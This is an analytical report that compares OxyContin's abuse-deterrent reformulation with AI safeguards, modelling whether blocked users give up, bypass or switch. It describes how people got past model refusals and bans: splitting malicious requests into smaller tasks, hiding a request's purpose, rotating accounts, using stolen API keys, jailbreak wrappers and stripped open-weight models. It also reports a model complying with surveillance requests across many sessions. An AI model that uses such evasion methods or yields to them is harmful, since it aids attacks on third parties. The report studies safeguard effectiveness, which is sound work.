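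AJMC's *Abuse-Deterrent Version of OxyContin Driving Spike in Hepatitis C Infection* reports a useful check. When Powell and colleagues split the states into two groups by misuse of painkillers other than OxyContin, infections grew at nearly the same rate in both. They acknowledged that cheap heroin may also have contributed to the national rise. The study has the same weakness as the research on heroin deaths, which is that states that used a lot of OxyContin also tended to use a lot of generic oxycodone. People also injected Opana ER, so some of the infections may have come from injected pills.

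Hepatitis C damages the liver slowly, and RAND attributes 20,000 American deaths to it in 2015. A count of overdoses in the first years after 2010 would miss most of this harm. R could therefore be close to 1 if we count only overdose deaths, but above 1 if we also count infections. An infected person can also pass the virus to someone the safeguard never blocked.

Powell and Pacula followed overdoses for longer in *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2021). States with more OxyContin misuse before 2010 later had larger increases in deaths involving fentanyl, and also in deaths involving non-opioids such as cocaine. They concluded that the reformulation had helped illegal drug markets grow and had raised the overall overdose rate. This is a worse result than in the earlier studies, which found the total unchanged. The overall rate already reflects any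 lives saved by then among people who never started on crushable OxyContin. But a longer period also gives other events more time to affect states differently, and fentanyl reached different states at different times.

### What patients and payers bear

Patients who take their medicine as directed may have to pay more for protection they don't need. In the 2016 fiscal year, abuse-deterrent products made up 1.9 percent of the opioids dispensed by the US Department of Veterans Affairs but 37 percent of its opioid spending, according to a policy brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. A deterrent product therefore cost about 30 times as much as the average alternative. Much of that gap is probably the usual price difference between brand-name and generic drugs. The brief argues that reformulation prolongs this price difference, because a maker whose old patents are running out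 can obtain new ones on the abuse-deterrent version.

One health insurer estimated that a law requiring it to cover abuse-deterrent opioids could cost it $400 million a year, though an insurer has an interest in a high estimate. Canada's health ministry decided in 2016 not to require tamper resistance for all controlled-release oxycodone. It expected the requirement to raise costs and have little or no effect on problematic opioid use.

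American doctors have not widely adopted abuse-deterrent opioids. The drugs' share of opioid prescriptions fell from 2.2 percent in 2011 to 1.8 percent in 2019, according to Wolfe (2020), in *Reformulated Oxycontin Creating Public Health Problems*, his testimony to the FDA's advisers for Public Citizen. Because about 98 percent of prescriptions were for opioids without a deterrent, users blocked from misusing one product had plenty of other lawful ones to look for.

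Critics such as Jeffrey Singer, a physician at the Cato Institute, want the government to stop promoting abuse-deterrent opioids. The Cato Institute objects to the drugs' cost and to users' move to heroin. It also objects on ethical grounds to formulations that irritate the nose or bring on withdrawal, because they hurt the user on purpose. It compares these formulations to the industrial alcohol that the US government ordered manufacturers to poison during Prohibition, which killed an estimated 10,000 people. The comparison fits hard tablets such as OxyContin and Opana ER poorly, because nobody designed them to injure anyone. The institute's claim that the benefits appear to be nonexistent also goes too far, since most of the FDA's advisers accepted in 2020 that the new OxyContin had reduced snorting and injecting.

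In July 2017, the month Endo agreed to withdraw Opana ER, FDA Commissioner Scott Gottlieb still backed a transition to a market dominated by abuse-deterrent opioids. The agency treated Opana ER as one product whose risks had come to outweigh its benefits, and promised to keep reviewing the others. This product-by-product approach answers the critics' objection to Opana ER, but not their objection that people switched to heroin. As the Cato Institute argues, the FDA acted on a visible outbreak and tolerated the less visible harm of people switching to heroin. That harm is less visible because heroin deaths don't appear in the safety record of the painkiller the person used before.

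### Lost monitoring and refused defenders

AI safeguards could add harm in comparable ways, but these claims have not yet been tested. For example, safeguards may lead someone to switch to a model stripped of safeguards and run on private hardware, where no provider can notice an attack in preparation, close an account or warn the victim.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude in attacks on about 30 organizations. Anthropic detected the activity, closed the accounts and notified victims. In this case, monitoring helped after the attackers had got past Claude's refusals.

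A small extension of the formula shows when losing sight of users matters. Take a hosted model that the provider monitors, and suppose it now adds refusals. Let q be the share of harm that monitoring was already preventing, and c the harm a person can do with the private model, as a fraction of what the hosted model would allow if nobody were watching. For someone who leaves, the relative harm of the substitute is

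r = c / (1 − q)

If c is 0.6, r is 0.75 when monitoring prevents 20 percent of the harm and 1.2 when it prevents half. The usual reply is that c is small because private models are weaker and slower. If c is 0.3, monitoring would have to prevent more than 70 percent of the harm for driving someone away to make things worse.

The value of q is unknown. Providers can list the accounts they caught but not the ones they missed. Misuse on private hardware is also harder to discover, so a count of known incidents will understate it. But many people probably try the guarded model first and leave a record there before switching to another. Those who rent a server to run a large open-weight model also still have an account with the hosting company.

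The other claim is that safeguards block defenders along with attackers. A security engineer may need to turn a crash into a working attack to prove that the flaw is urgent, but by default Fable 5 sends that request to a weaker model, as it would an attacker's. Fable 5's new classifier also increased false alarms.

Anthropic's adjusted safeguards for approved defenders should work well for large security teams. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find it harder to qualify or may never apply. Better classifiers can also reduce the burden, as the August update did for biology. But fallback rates and test scores don't show whether any flaw went unfixed for longer because a model refused to help, the harm that would count towards L.

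Defenders whose requests are refused can also switch to open-weight models. If those models are nearly as good as the guarded one, refusal does little to hinder either defenders or attackers. If they are much weaker, the safeguard holds attackers back but also hinders defenders more, so how quickly the provider can tell defenders from attackers matters a great deal.

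## What people refused by AI models do next

For AI models, the closest equivalent to Cicero and Ellis's interviews with OxyContin users is a study of posts on cybercrime forums. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched more than 100 million posts for mentions of AI and kept the 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. AI developers also publish reports about users they have banned. Some describe what a user did after a refusal, but the developers choose which cases to publish.

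### Jailbreaks that lasted a few days

Hughes and colleagues read 3,203 of the threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half spread over time and forums and half over topics. A language model picked the other 2,603 as discussions of AI-assisted coding and hacking. About a fifth of these had nothing to do with the subject. The model's picks alone would also have given a misleading picture, because they left out more common uses of AI. The findings are therefore judgments from wide reading, with no figures for how many blocked users gave up, got past the safeguard or switched.

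Early in the period, forum users had some success getting forbidden answers from mainstream chatbots. After late 2024, they complained that working jailbreaks were hard to find and usually lasted only a few days or a week. Many described DeepSeek, a Chinese model, as less strictly guarded than the American ones.

Discussion then shifted to open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers. A jailbreak for such a model keeps working because no developer can update the downloaded copy. But users found these models slower and far less useful than mainstream ones, and they needed powerful hardware to run them. In the formula, some people who would once have counted towards b, the share who bypass the safeguard, probably moved to s, the share who switch. The relative harm of their substitute was probably below 1 at the time.

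Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards cause beginners enough cost and trouble to keep misuse from growing to a large scale, even though people can get around them and motivated attackers will not be deterred. Some people paid others to get past the safeguards, which suggests the obstacle was real. In 2023, a forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of a real person and $75 for 90 of them. Customers who could easily have made the pictures with an ordinary chatbot would have had little reason to pay. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices as a rough measure of how well some safeguards work.

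### What beginners stood to gain

The forums offer some evidence that beginners had little to gain from an unguarded model, and if so, these obstacles prevented little harm. Beginners could already get ready-made attack scripts, free or for sale, and found them more useful than chatbots. Users who tried to write hacking tools with a chatbot often could not tell which part of the code had failed, and more experienced members mocked their results. Skilled programmers saved time with chatbots, but mostly on ordinary programming that no safeguard blocks.

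A beginner who gives up on ChatGPT and commits the crime with an old script instead has found a substitute, even though the script is not an AI model. If the chatbot would have added little, an attack with the script does about as much harm as one with the chatbot's help, so the script's relative harm is close to 1. A study that looked only for switches between AI models would count this person as a success for the safeguard.

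According to *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, a University of Edinburgh statement about the research, safeguards on the major chatbots are having "significant effects in reducing harm". The evidence doesn't go that far, because the researchers didn't count crimes or victims. They found that people had trouble getting what they wanted from the chatbots, which is a reason to expect less harm.

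### What forum talk leaves out

Anyone can join most of these forums, so skilled gangs and state agencies have little reason to discuss their methods there. Some members may have moved to Telegram or Discord. People who find a good jailbreak may keep it to themselves, since publishing it helps the developer block it. Complaints that jailbreaks are hard to find may therefore partly reflect secrecy.

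A decline in discussion is also hard to interpret. Threads about mass-producing web articles with AI declined steadily after an early peak, and Hughes and colleagues think this may be because the methods had begun to work. Threads about criminal chatbots also declined, but in those they found mostly complaints and requests for free access, and little sign of success. The content of the posts, rather than the number of threads, supports treating the two cases differently. They also argue that real gains would have produced a visible trade in tools and guides, as earlier innovations in cybercrime did.

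The data end before the models of 2026, and some later assessments are more alarming. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers moving from early experiments to "industrial-scale application" of AI models. Four months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described individuals running campaigns that a year earlier would have needed teams of skilled operators.

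The sources may disagree partly because they cover different cases. The forums mainly show ordinary criminals and beginners, while Anthropic selected its most notable and novel cases. Hughes and colleagues also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Safeguards could be holding back most beginners while a few capable users get a great deal of help.

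### WormGPT and other criminal chatbots

WormGPT is the best known of the chatbots that criminals advertise as free of safeguards. Until late 2024, sellers promoted new ones on most of the major forums, often claiming to have trained them on hacking material. The press covered them heavily, but Hughes and colleagues never found more than 25 threads discussing WormGPT at any one time. They saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned from these chatbots or built working tools with them.

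The self-described developers of one of these chatbots withdrew it and accused the media of misrepresenting it. They said it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT" and that they had built it on GPT-J 6B, an open model anyone could download. Someone who bought it after ChatGPT refused a request had switched to a much weaker model.

Some buyers of other criminal chatbots were actually using a mainstream model. Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows* describes a separate study of 163 threads on 21 forums, from January to July 2025. Fifty of the threads were about criminal AI products, and WormGPT accounted for 26 percent of the product mentions. Many of the products were wrappers, meaning the seller passed each request to a mainstream model together with a jailbreak. A wrapper's customers bypass the mainstream model's safeguards, perhaps without knowing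 it. The service fails once the model's developer blocks the jailbreak, which may be one reason so many of these services were short-lived. The name of a criminal's chatbot is therefore not enough to tell whether the criminal has switched models or found a bypass.

Jailbreaking was still a common subject in those seven months. This is consistent with the complaints that Hughes and colleagues found, because people whose jailbreaks stop working within days have to keep looking for new ones. Mainstream products also remained the usual starting point. ChatGPT came up in 52.5 percent of the threads that mentioned lawful AI products, and DeepSeek in 27.9 percent.

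Some people preferred local models for privacy, since a provider can store and read what its users type. They were avoiding monitoring as well as refusals, so a model that never refused anyone but reported criminals to the police might drive away the same users.

### Stolen and resold accounts

A ban blocks a person and not just a request, so people usually get around it by using another account. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in chatbot accounts, much like the older trade in social media accounts, along with requests for help in evading bans. However, many buyers wanted a cheaper premium account or had reached their usage limits, so the sale of an account doesn't prove that a safeguard had blocked the buyer.

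Anthropic's September report, which covers activity it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, describes larger cases. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to evade usage limits and detection, while a program generated at least 300 fake news stories. Anthropic banned the accounts but expects the people behind them to try again. A French-speaking hacktivist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model at the key owner's expense. The hacktivist targeted 42 organizations, including European political parties and media, and broke into at least 14.

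A stolen key gets around account enforcement but not refusals or classifiers, because the requests still go to the same guarded model. It also disguises the user, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner. Criminals also value stolen keys because they can sell them or use them to run attacks without paying for the computing. Stealing a key is therefore a bypass in the formula's sense only if the thief would otherwise have faced a ban.

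Buyers of resold access can't be sure which model they are getting. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic credentials and sold them to other resellers.

### Refusals with a known next step

In a few cases, the developers' reports describe both a refusal and what the user did next. The table sorts the clearest ones by the three responses in the formula. Most come from Anthropic's September report, and the campaign against Japan's prime minister comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

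| User | What the model refused | What the user did next | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian propagandist in the Central African Republic | To name real people as militants, so that security forces would act against them | Attributed claims to anonymous sources instead | Bypass, with part of the harm removed |
| Seller of election manipulation in Malaysia | Several requests, including some for a document Claude identified as defamatory | Negotiated milder wording and kept building | Bypass |
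| User linked to local security services in China | To produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest | Asked again and got guidance naming 10 private citizens as targets | Bypass |
| Malware developer in Iran | Nine of ten openly malicious requests | Divided the work into smaller tasks, with more success | Bypass |
| User linked to Chinese law enforcement | To plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister | Reported later that the campaign had gone ahead | Switching |
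| Recruiter of informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria | To help with covert interrogation and large numbers of fake identities | Not reported | Unknown |

The bypasses restored different amounts of harm. In the Central African Republic, the propaganda continued, but Claude did not supply the accusations that could have led to the arrest or death of a named person. The relative harm of that bypass, v in the formula, could be well below 1. In the Chinese case, the user obtained a list of people to interrogate or keep under close watch, so the refusal achieved little. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards worked unevenly in the related Chinese cases, and that in one Claude complied across many sessions without intervention.

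Each of these people wanted help with one project and could often get enough of it by asking differently, so none of them needed a universal jailbreak. Much of the work also looked like ordinary writing or programming when the model saw only part of it. The hours spent in the safeguard tests therefore probably overstate the effort this kind of misuse requires.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests for missile guidance software from a group of weapons engineers in Yemen. The engineers responded by hiding the software's purpose and spreading the work over many sessions. They also built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and they still had the toolkit after the ban. Similarly, a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a mass surveillance system that runs on local models,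 and Anthropic reports that banning the consultant did not stop the system's deployment.

### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

The clearest case of switching began in mid-October 2025. According to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The campaign had kept five of its six planned lines of attack. The refusal had delayed it by about two weeks at most.

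OpenAI does not say what replaced ChatGPT. The user's reports on the wider program mention DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models, running on the program's own computers. They also mention hundreds of staff, who could have finished the plan without any AI. The replacement may therefore have been another model, human work or both.

The campaign reached very few people. By late November, the most-watched of its videos that OpenAI found had four views, and its most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The refusal probably wasn't the reason. According to the user, social media platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Campaigns that did use ChatGPT have often done no better, including two that OpenAI described four months later in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). If this campaign would also have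 failed with ChatGPT's help, then r, the relative harm of the substitute, was close to 1, but there was little harm to prevent.

Those two later campaigns are also evidence that users do not always move to the least guarded model. Their operators were probably in China, where OpenAI does not offer its models, so they reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which hide a user's location. Chinese models were available to them, and OpenAI says it cannot determine why they used ChatGPT anyway. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident for one of the groups, and OpenAI does not report what the group did next.

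Other users work with several models at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that came back after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. The operator in Bangladesh did something similar with pictures, because Claude doesn't generate images. Neither case shows someone going to another provider because of a refusal, since the users may have just needed a tool that could make videos or images.

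People who use several models are hard to assign to b or s, just as OxyContin users who switched to heroin were hard to separate from those who added it. One person may get the harmless-looking parts of a project from a guarded model and the rest from an unguarded one. In such cases, the formula works better if it counts blocked tasks instead of people.

### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

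On 10 February 2026, a shooter killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI had closed one of her ChatGPT accounts in June 2025. In a letter to the Canadian government, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had flagged the account. Human reviewers then found no credible and imminent plan for violence that met the company's threshold for telling the police.

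OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, but the company discovered the shooter's second account only after her name became public. O'Leary's letter does not give the date the shooter opened it or describe what she used it for. She may have opened it after the ban, bypassing account enforcement, or she may already have had it, in which case OpenAI missed it when closing the first account. Nothing in the letter indicates that either account helped her carry out the attack, so the case does not show how much harm a bypass can do.

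Banning an account and warning the police are different safeguards. A ban withdraws the model's help, but the person may still be dangerous. O'Leary writes that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible and that, if it discovered the account today, it would refer it to the police. A referral could help even if the person has another account or uses no AI at all.

### Why people who gave up rarely appear

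Developers' reports overrepresent users who kept going after a refusal, because someone who asks for help with a crime, is refused and drops the idea leaves almost nothing to investigate. For example, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It chose these from among its banned accounts because they contained enough detail to study the attackers' techniques. The account of someone who quit after one refusal would rarely contain that much detail.

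People who switch models are almost as hard to detect, because an account that goes quiet looks the same to the provider whether its owner gave up or moved to another model. OpenAI would not have learned that the Takaichi campaign had continued if the user had not come back for help with the status report. In another case, OpenAI told Anthropic about returning offenders on OpenAI's platform, and the tip led Anthropic to a Kenyan operation that was using Claude to write political tweets in batches of 50. Anthropic does not say whether the same people were behind the activity on both platforms, or which model they used first.

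Providers' reports can overstate how often blocked people find a bypass, as an invented example shows. Suppose a safeguard blocks 1,000 people, of whom 700 give up, 200 switch to another source and 100 find a bypass. The provider documents one in ten bypasses, one in a hundred switches and nobody who gave up. It detects bypasses more often because they happen on its own platform. Its report contains 10 bypasses and 2 switches, so 83 percent of the published cases are bypasses, although only 10 percent of the blocked people found one. If another 10,000 people had tried and given up, the report would contain the same 12 cases.

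The forums have a similar gap, because people who lose interest in cybercrime stop posting about it. The OxyContin interviews also missed most people who gave up, but they included a few who said they had stopped. The developers' cases include no confirmed example of someone giving up, but that is very weak evidence about how many people do.

Even the absence of misuse is hard to interpret. The cases in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found none involving Fable or the Mythos class except one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Blocked users may have given up, or they may have switched to an older Claude model with lighter safeguards, which would be substitution within a single company. Some misuse may also have escaped detection. Fable 5 had been public for less than three months when the reporting period ended, so cases had little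 time to build up.

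## How capable the alternatives to a guarded AI model are

Someone whom Claude Fable 5 refuses can open another program within minutes, but switching does harm only as far as the other program can do the job. The formula expresses this as r, the relative harm of the substitute. Since g, b and s add up to one, the share of harm that a safeguard removes is

1 − R = g + b·(1 − v) + s·(1 − r)

A safeguard prevents all the harm that people would have done if they give up when blocked. If they switch to a substitute that can do a fraction r of the original harm, it prevents only 1 − r of that harm. Suppose half of the blocked people switch. If the substitute does 90 percent of the original harm, the reduction in harm from this half is only 5 percent of the total (0.5 × 0.1). If the substitute does 20 percent, the reduction is 40 percent (0.5 × 0.8).

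A blocked user can turn to another company's commercial model, which may be easier to jailbreak, or to an open-weight model. Some open-weight models, called stripped models, have been changed so that they no longer refuse requests. The user can also turn to ordinary tools such as search engines, security scanners and ready-made attack scripts.

The user can pick among these, so r depends much more on the best substitute they can find and operate than on the average quality of the alternatives.

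### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in time, by taking an open model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this for 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with a score of 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, led the open-weight models with 337, a score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

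This kind of lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

The measured lag of open models also depends on the test. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on tests with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate may better reflect how far behind open models are on unfamiliar tasks.

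For hacking, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The best open model then was GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show whether the lag has grown since July.

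Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model in April, and open-weight models reach it in October. For about six months, r is below 1, and the safeguard protects something people can't easily get elsewhere. UK AISI describes this kind of gap as preparation time for defenders. After October, r is close to 1. If a bypass also restores the full harm (v = 1), the equation above becomes 1 − R = g, and the safeguard is useful only against people who give up.

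But by then the developer has probably released a stronger closed model with abilities that no open model can match. If the lag stays at six months, safeguards always protect some abilities, each for only about six months.

### Kimi K3 in a simulated attack

A lag in months doesn't show how much of a job the weaker model can do. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured this more directly after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compares Kimi K3 with the strongest American models, whose system-level safeguards the testers had switched off. This is the right comparison for r because r compares the substitute with the unprotected product.

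One test, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In another test, the model receives 41 known flaws in the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser and tries to build attacks that exploit them. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

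| Measure | Kimi K3 | Strongest American models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
| Complete network attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 | 0.14 to 0.17 |
| Arbitrary code execution in 41 browser tasks | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |

Depending on the measure, Kimi K3 was 60 percent as good as the best closed models, about 15 percent as good, or no good at all. The average step reached is a reasonable guide if an attacker can already profit halfway through the network. If the harm comes only at the end, the count of complete attacks is a better guide, although a rate estimated from one success in ten attempts is very uncertain. An expert can finish by hand an attack that the model started and a novice can't, so r is higher for experts.

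UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete attack that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it a way in. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation, which had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path to the goal that its designers had deliberately included.

A weaker model may also make up for some of its failures by being cheap enough to run many times. UK AISI reports that, at list prices, a long attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. If each attempt has an independent 10 percent chance of success, 12 attempts give a 72 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹²), which is about what the best closed model achieves in one attempt. Repeated attempts help someone looking for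 flaws in a downloaded program, where a failure costs only money, but they help much less against a live network, where the first failure may alert the victim.

### GLM-5.3 and the Firefox fixes

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, narrowed the gap in ability. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks to strengthen safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, compared with 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected defenders in April, and 171 for the leading closed models in October. Mantell and Stewart caution that some scores come from only a few tests.

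Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, but failed against guarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this comparison, but Epoch AI independently supports the finding about GLM-5.3's ability.

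Epoch AI's experiment concerned the patch gap, the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. During that time, anyone can study the fix to find the flaw it repairs. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six recent releases of the Firefox browser. The resulting attacks let a malicious website read files on a visitor's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. An attacker did not need the best closed model for this task, so a safeguard on that model would have prevented little of the harm.

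### Models that no longer refuse

The leading open-weight models seldom refuse hacking work, so removing their refusals makes less difference there than one might expect. In the joint evaluation, Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The safety organization SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks or its biology tasks with possible harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found GLM-5.2 potentially harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but added that people who host it themselves can get around its safeguards.

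Refusals are more common for terrorism. In the pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, Tech Against Terrorism, an organization that works against terrorist use of the internet, asked 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, for help with terrorist activity. The testers sent each request once, without a jailbreak or follow-up, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they warned about the danger but supplied the content anyway. As a worst case, the testers included two versions stripped of their safeguards, which complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests.

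The 57 percent is an average over many models, and someone looking for help can try several. Refusals are not independent, because models tend to refuse the same things. They turned down about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security and planning. If refusals were independent, five models would all fully refuse a request only 6 percent of the time (0.57⁵).

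Models complied with 17 percent of requests that openly mentioned harm, but with 42 percent when the same requests mentioned research. Some people who want forbidden help therefore don't need a model stripped of its safeguards. The two safest models were Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, so open and closed models did not divide sharply on safety.

A compliance rate doesn't measure how useful the answers are. The smallest models in the pilot had 7 billion parameters, and a model that size may answer every request and still provide little useful information. Tech Against Terrorism tried to measure usefulness by comparing the answers with what a competent person could find through web searches, and judged that about a third of all answers gave meaningful help beyond that. It did not test whether anyone could carry out the advice.

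Models stripped of their safeguards are easy to find. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. That figure is a count of files and doesn't measure how many people use the models or how capable they are.

Running the most capable open-weight models is harder than downloading them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai helped to write, that the largest ones need so much computing power and expertise that the risk is concentrated among well-resourced actors. But a criminal can rent the computers or pay for a service that runs a model with its safeguards removed. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched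 the best closed models from a year earlier or less. A person limited to a home computer therefore has a substitute perhaps a year behind the best closed models, while someone with money to rent servers has one a few months behind.

### Ordinary tools

Many attackers can still work without AI, as they did for decades. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that, even without Mythos-class models, researchers can already find many of the bugs those models find. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues from a practitioner's perspective that opportunistic criminals have little use for newly discovered flaws because years-old flaws still get them into plenty of systems. As of September 2026, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks through previously unknown flaws, but expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job.

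For these criminals, as for the beginners on the cybercrime forums, r is close to 1 no matter how far open-weight models lag behind guarded ones. The value of r is lowest for tasks that ordinary tools can't do and open-weight models can't do yet. These are only some of the tasks that a guarded model refuses.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over a jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable 5 centred on how the model compared with other tools. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt it past its safeguards, and it identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June.

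The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. On 26 June, the government allowed a set of American organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

During the suspension, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had exposed no ability unique to the Mythos class and had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin. The company had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion,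 but it named the models, so others with access to Amazon's report could repeat the comparison.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that could produce the same demonstration.

In the formula, the classifier lowered b, the share who bypass the safeguard, and raised s, the share who switch. When v and r are both 1, as they appear to have been for this task, that exchange leaves R unchanged. The extra false alarms added to L, the burden on legitimate users. On this evidence, the new classifier made the model slightly worse for honest programmers and did little to hinder attackers on this task.

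There is still a reasonable case for the fix. On 12 June, nobody outside a small group knew whether the technique could unlock more dangerous abilities, and a method that unlocks something trivial might work on something serious with a few changes. Blocking it may also have been necessary to get the government to lift the controls. But the suspension withdrew one model over something that other models still on sale could do.

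### A scale for the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic drew the lesson that developers and governments need an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In early July, it published a draft that it had worked on with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A jailbreak gets a score on four axes:

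| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or weaker models can do the same | Output at expert level, or a large saving of time for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
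| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The sum of the scores sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, and the jailbreak gets the lowest rating, CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. If Anthropic's comparison was right, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's removal from the market would get that rating.

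Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then, when no other tool could, would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would score zero because every scanner now detects the flaw.

The same principle applies to what Fable 5's classifiers should block. They are meant to stop the model from finding vulnerabilities only when other widely available models can't find them. As open-weight models improve, the classifiers should block fewer requests, and defenders should get more help. If nobody updates a safeguard in this way, it becomes less useful against attackers but burdens everyone else as much as before.

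Capability gain is the right measure for people who would switch to a substitute, because a safeguard can prevent only the harm they couldn't do with that substitute. The measure undercounts the benefit for people who would give up. If a teenager asks one chatbot for help with an attack, is refused and loses interest, the teenager causes no harm, even if ten other programs would have answered. A jailbreak rated CJS-0 could still have helped that teenager.

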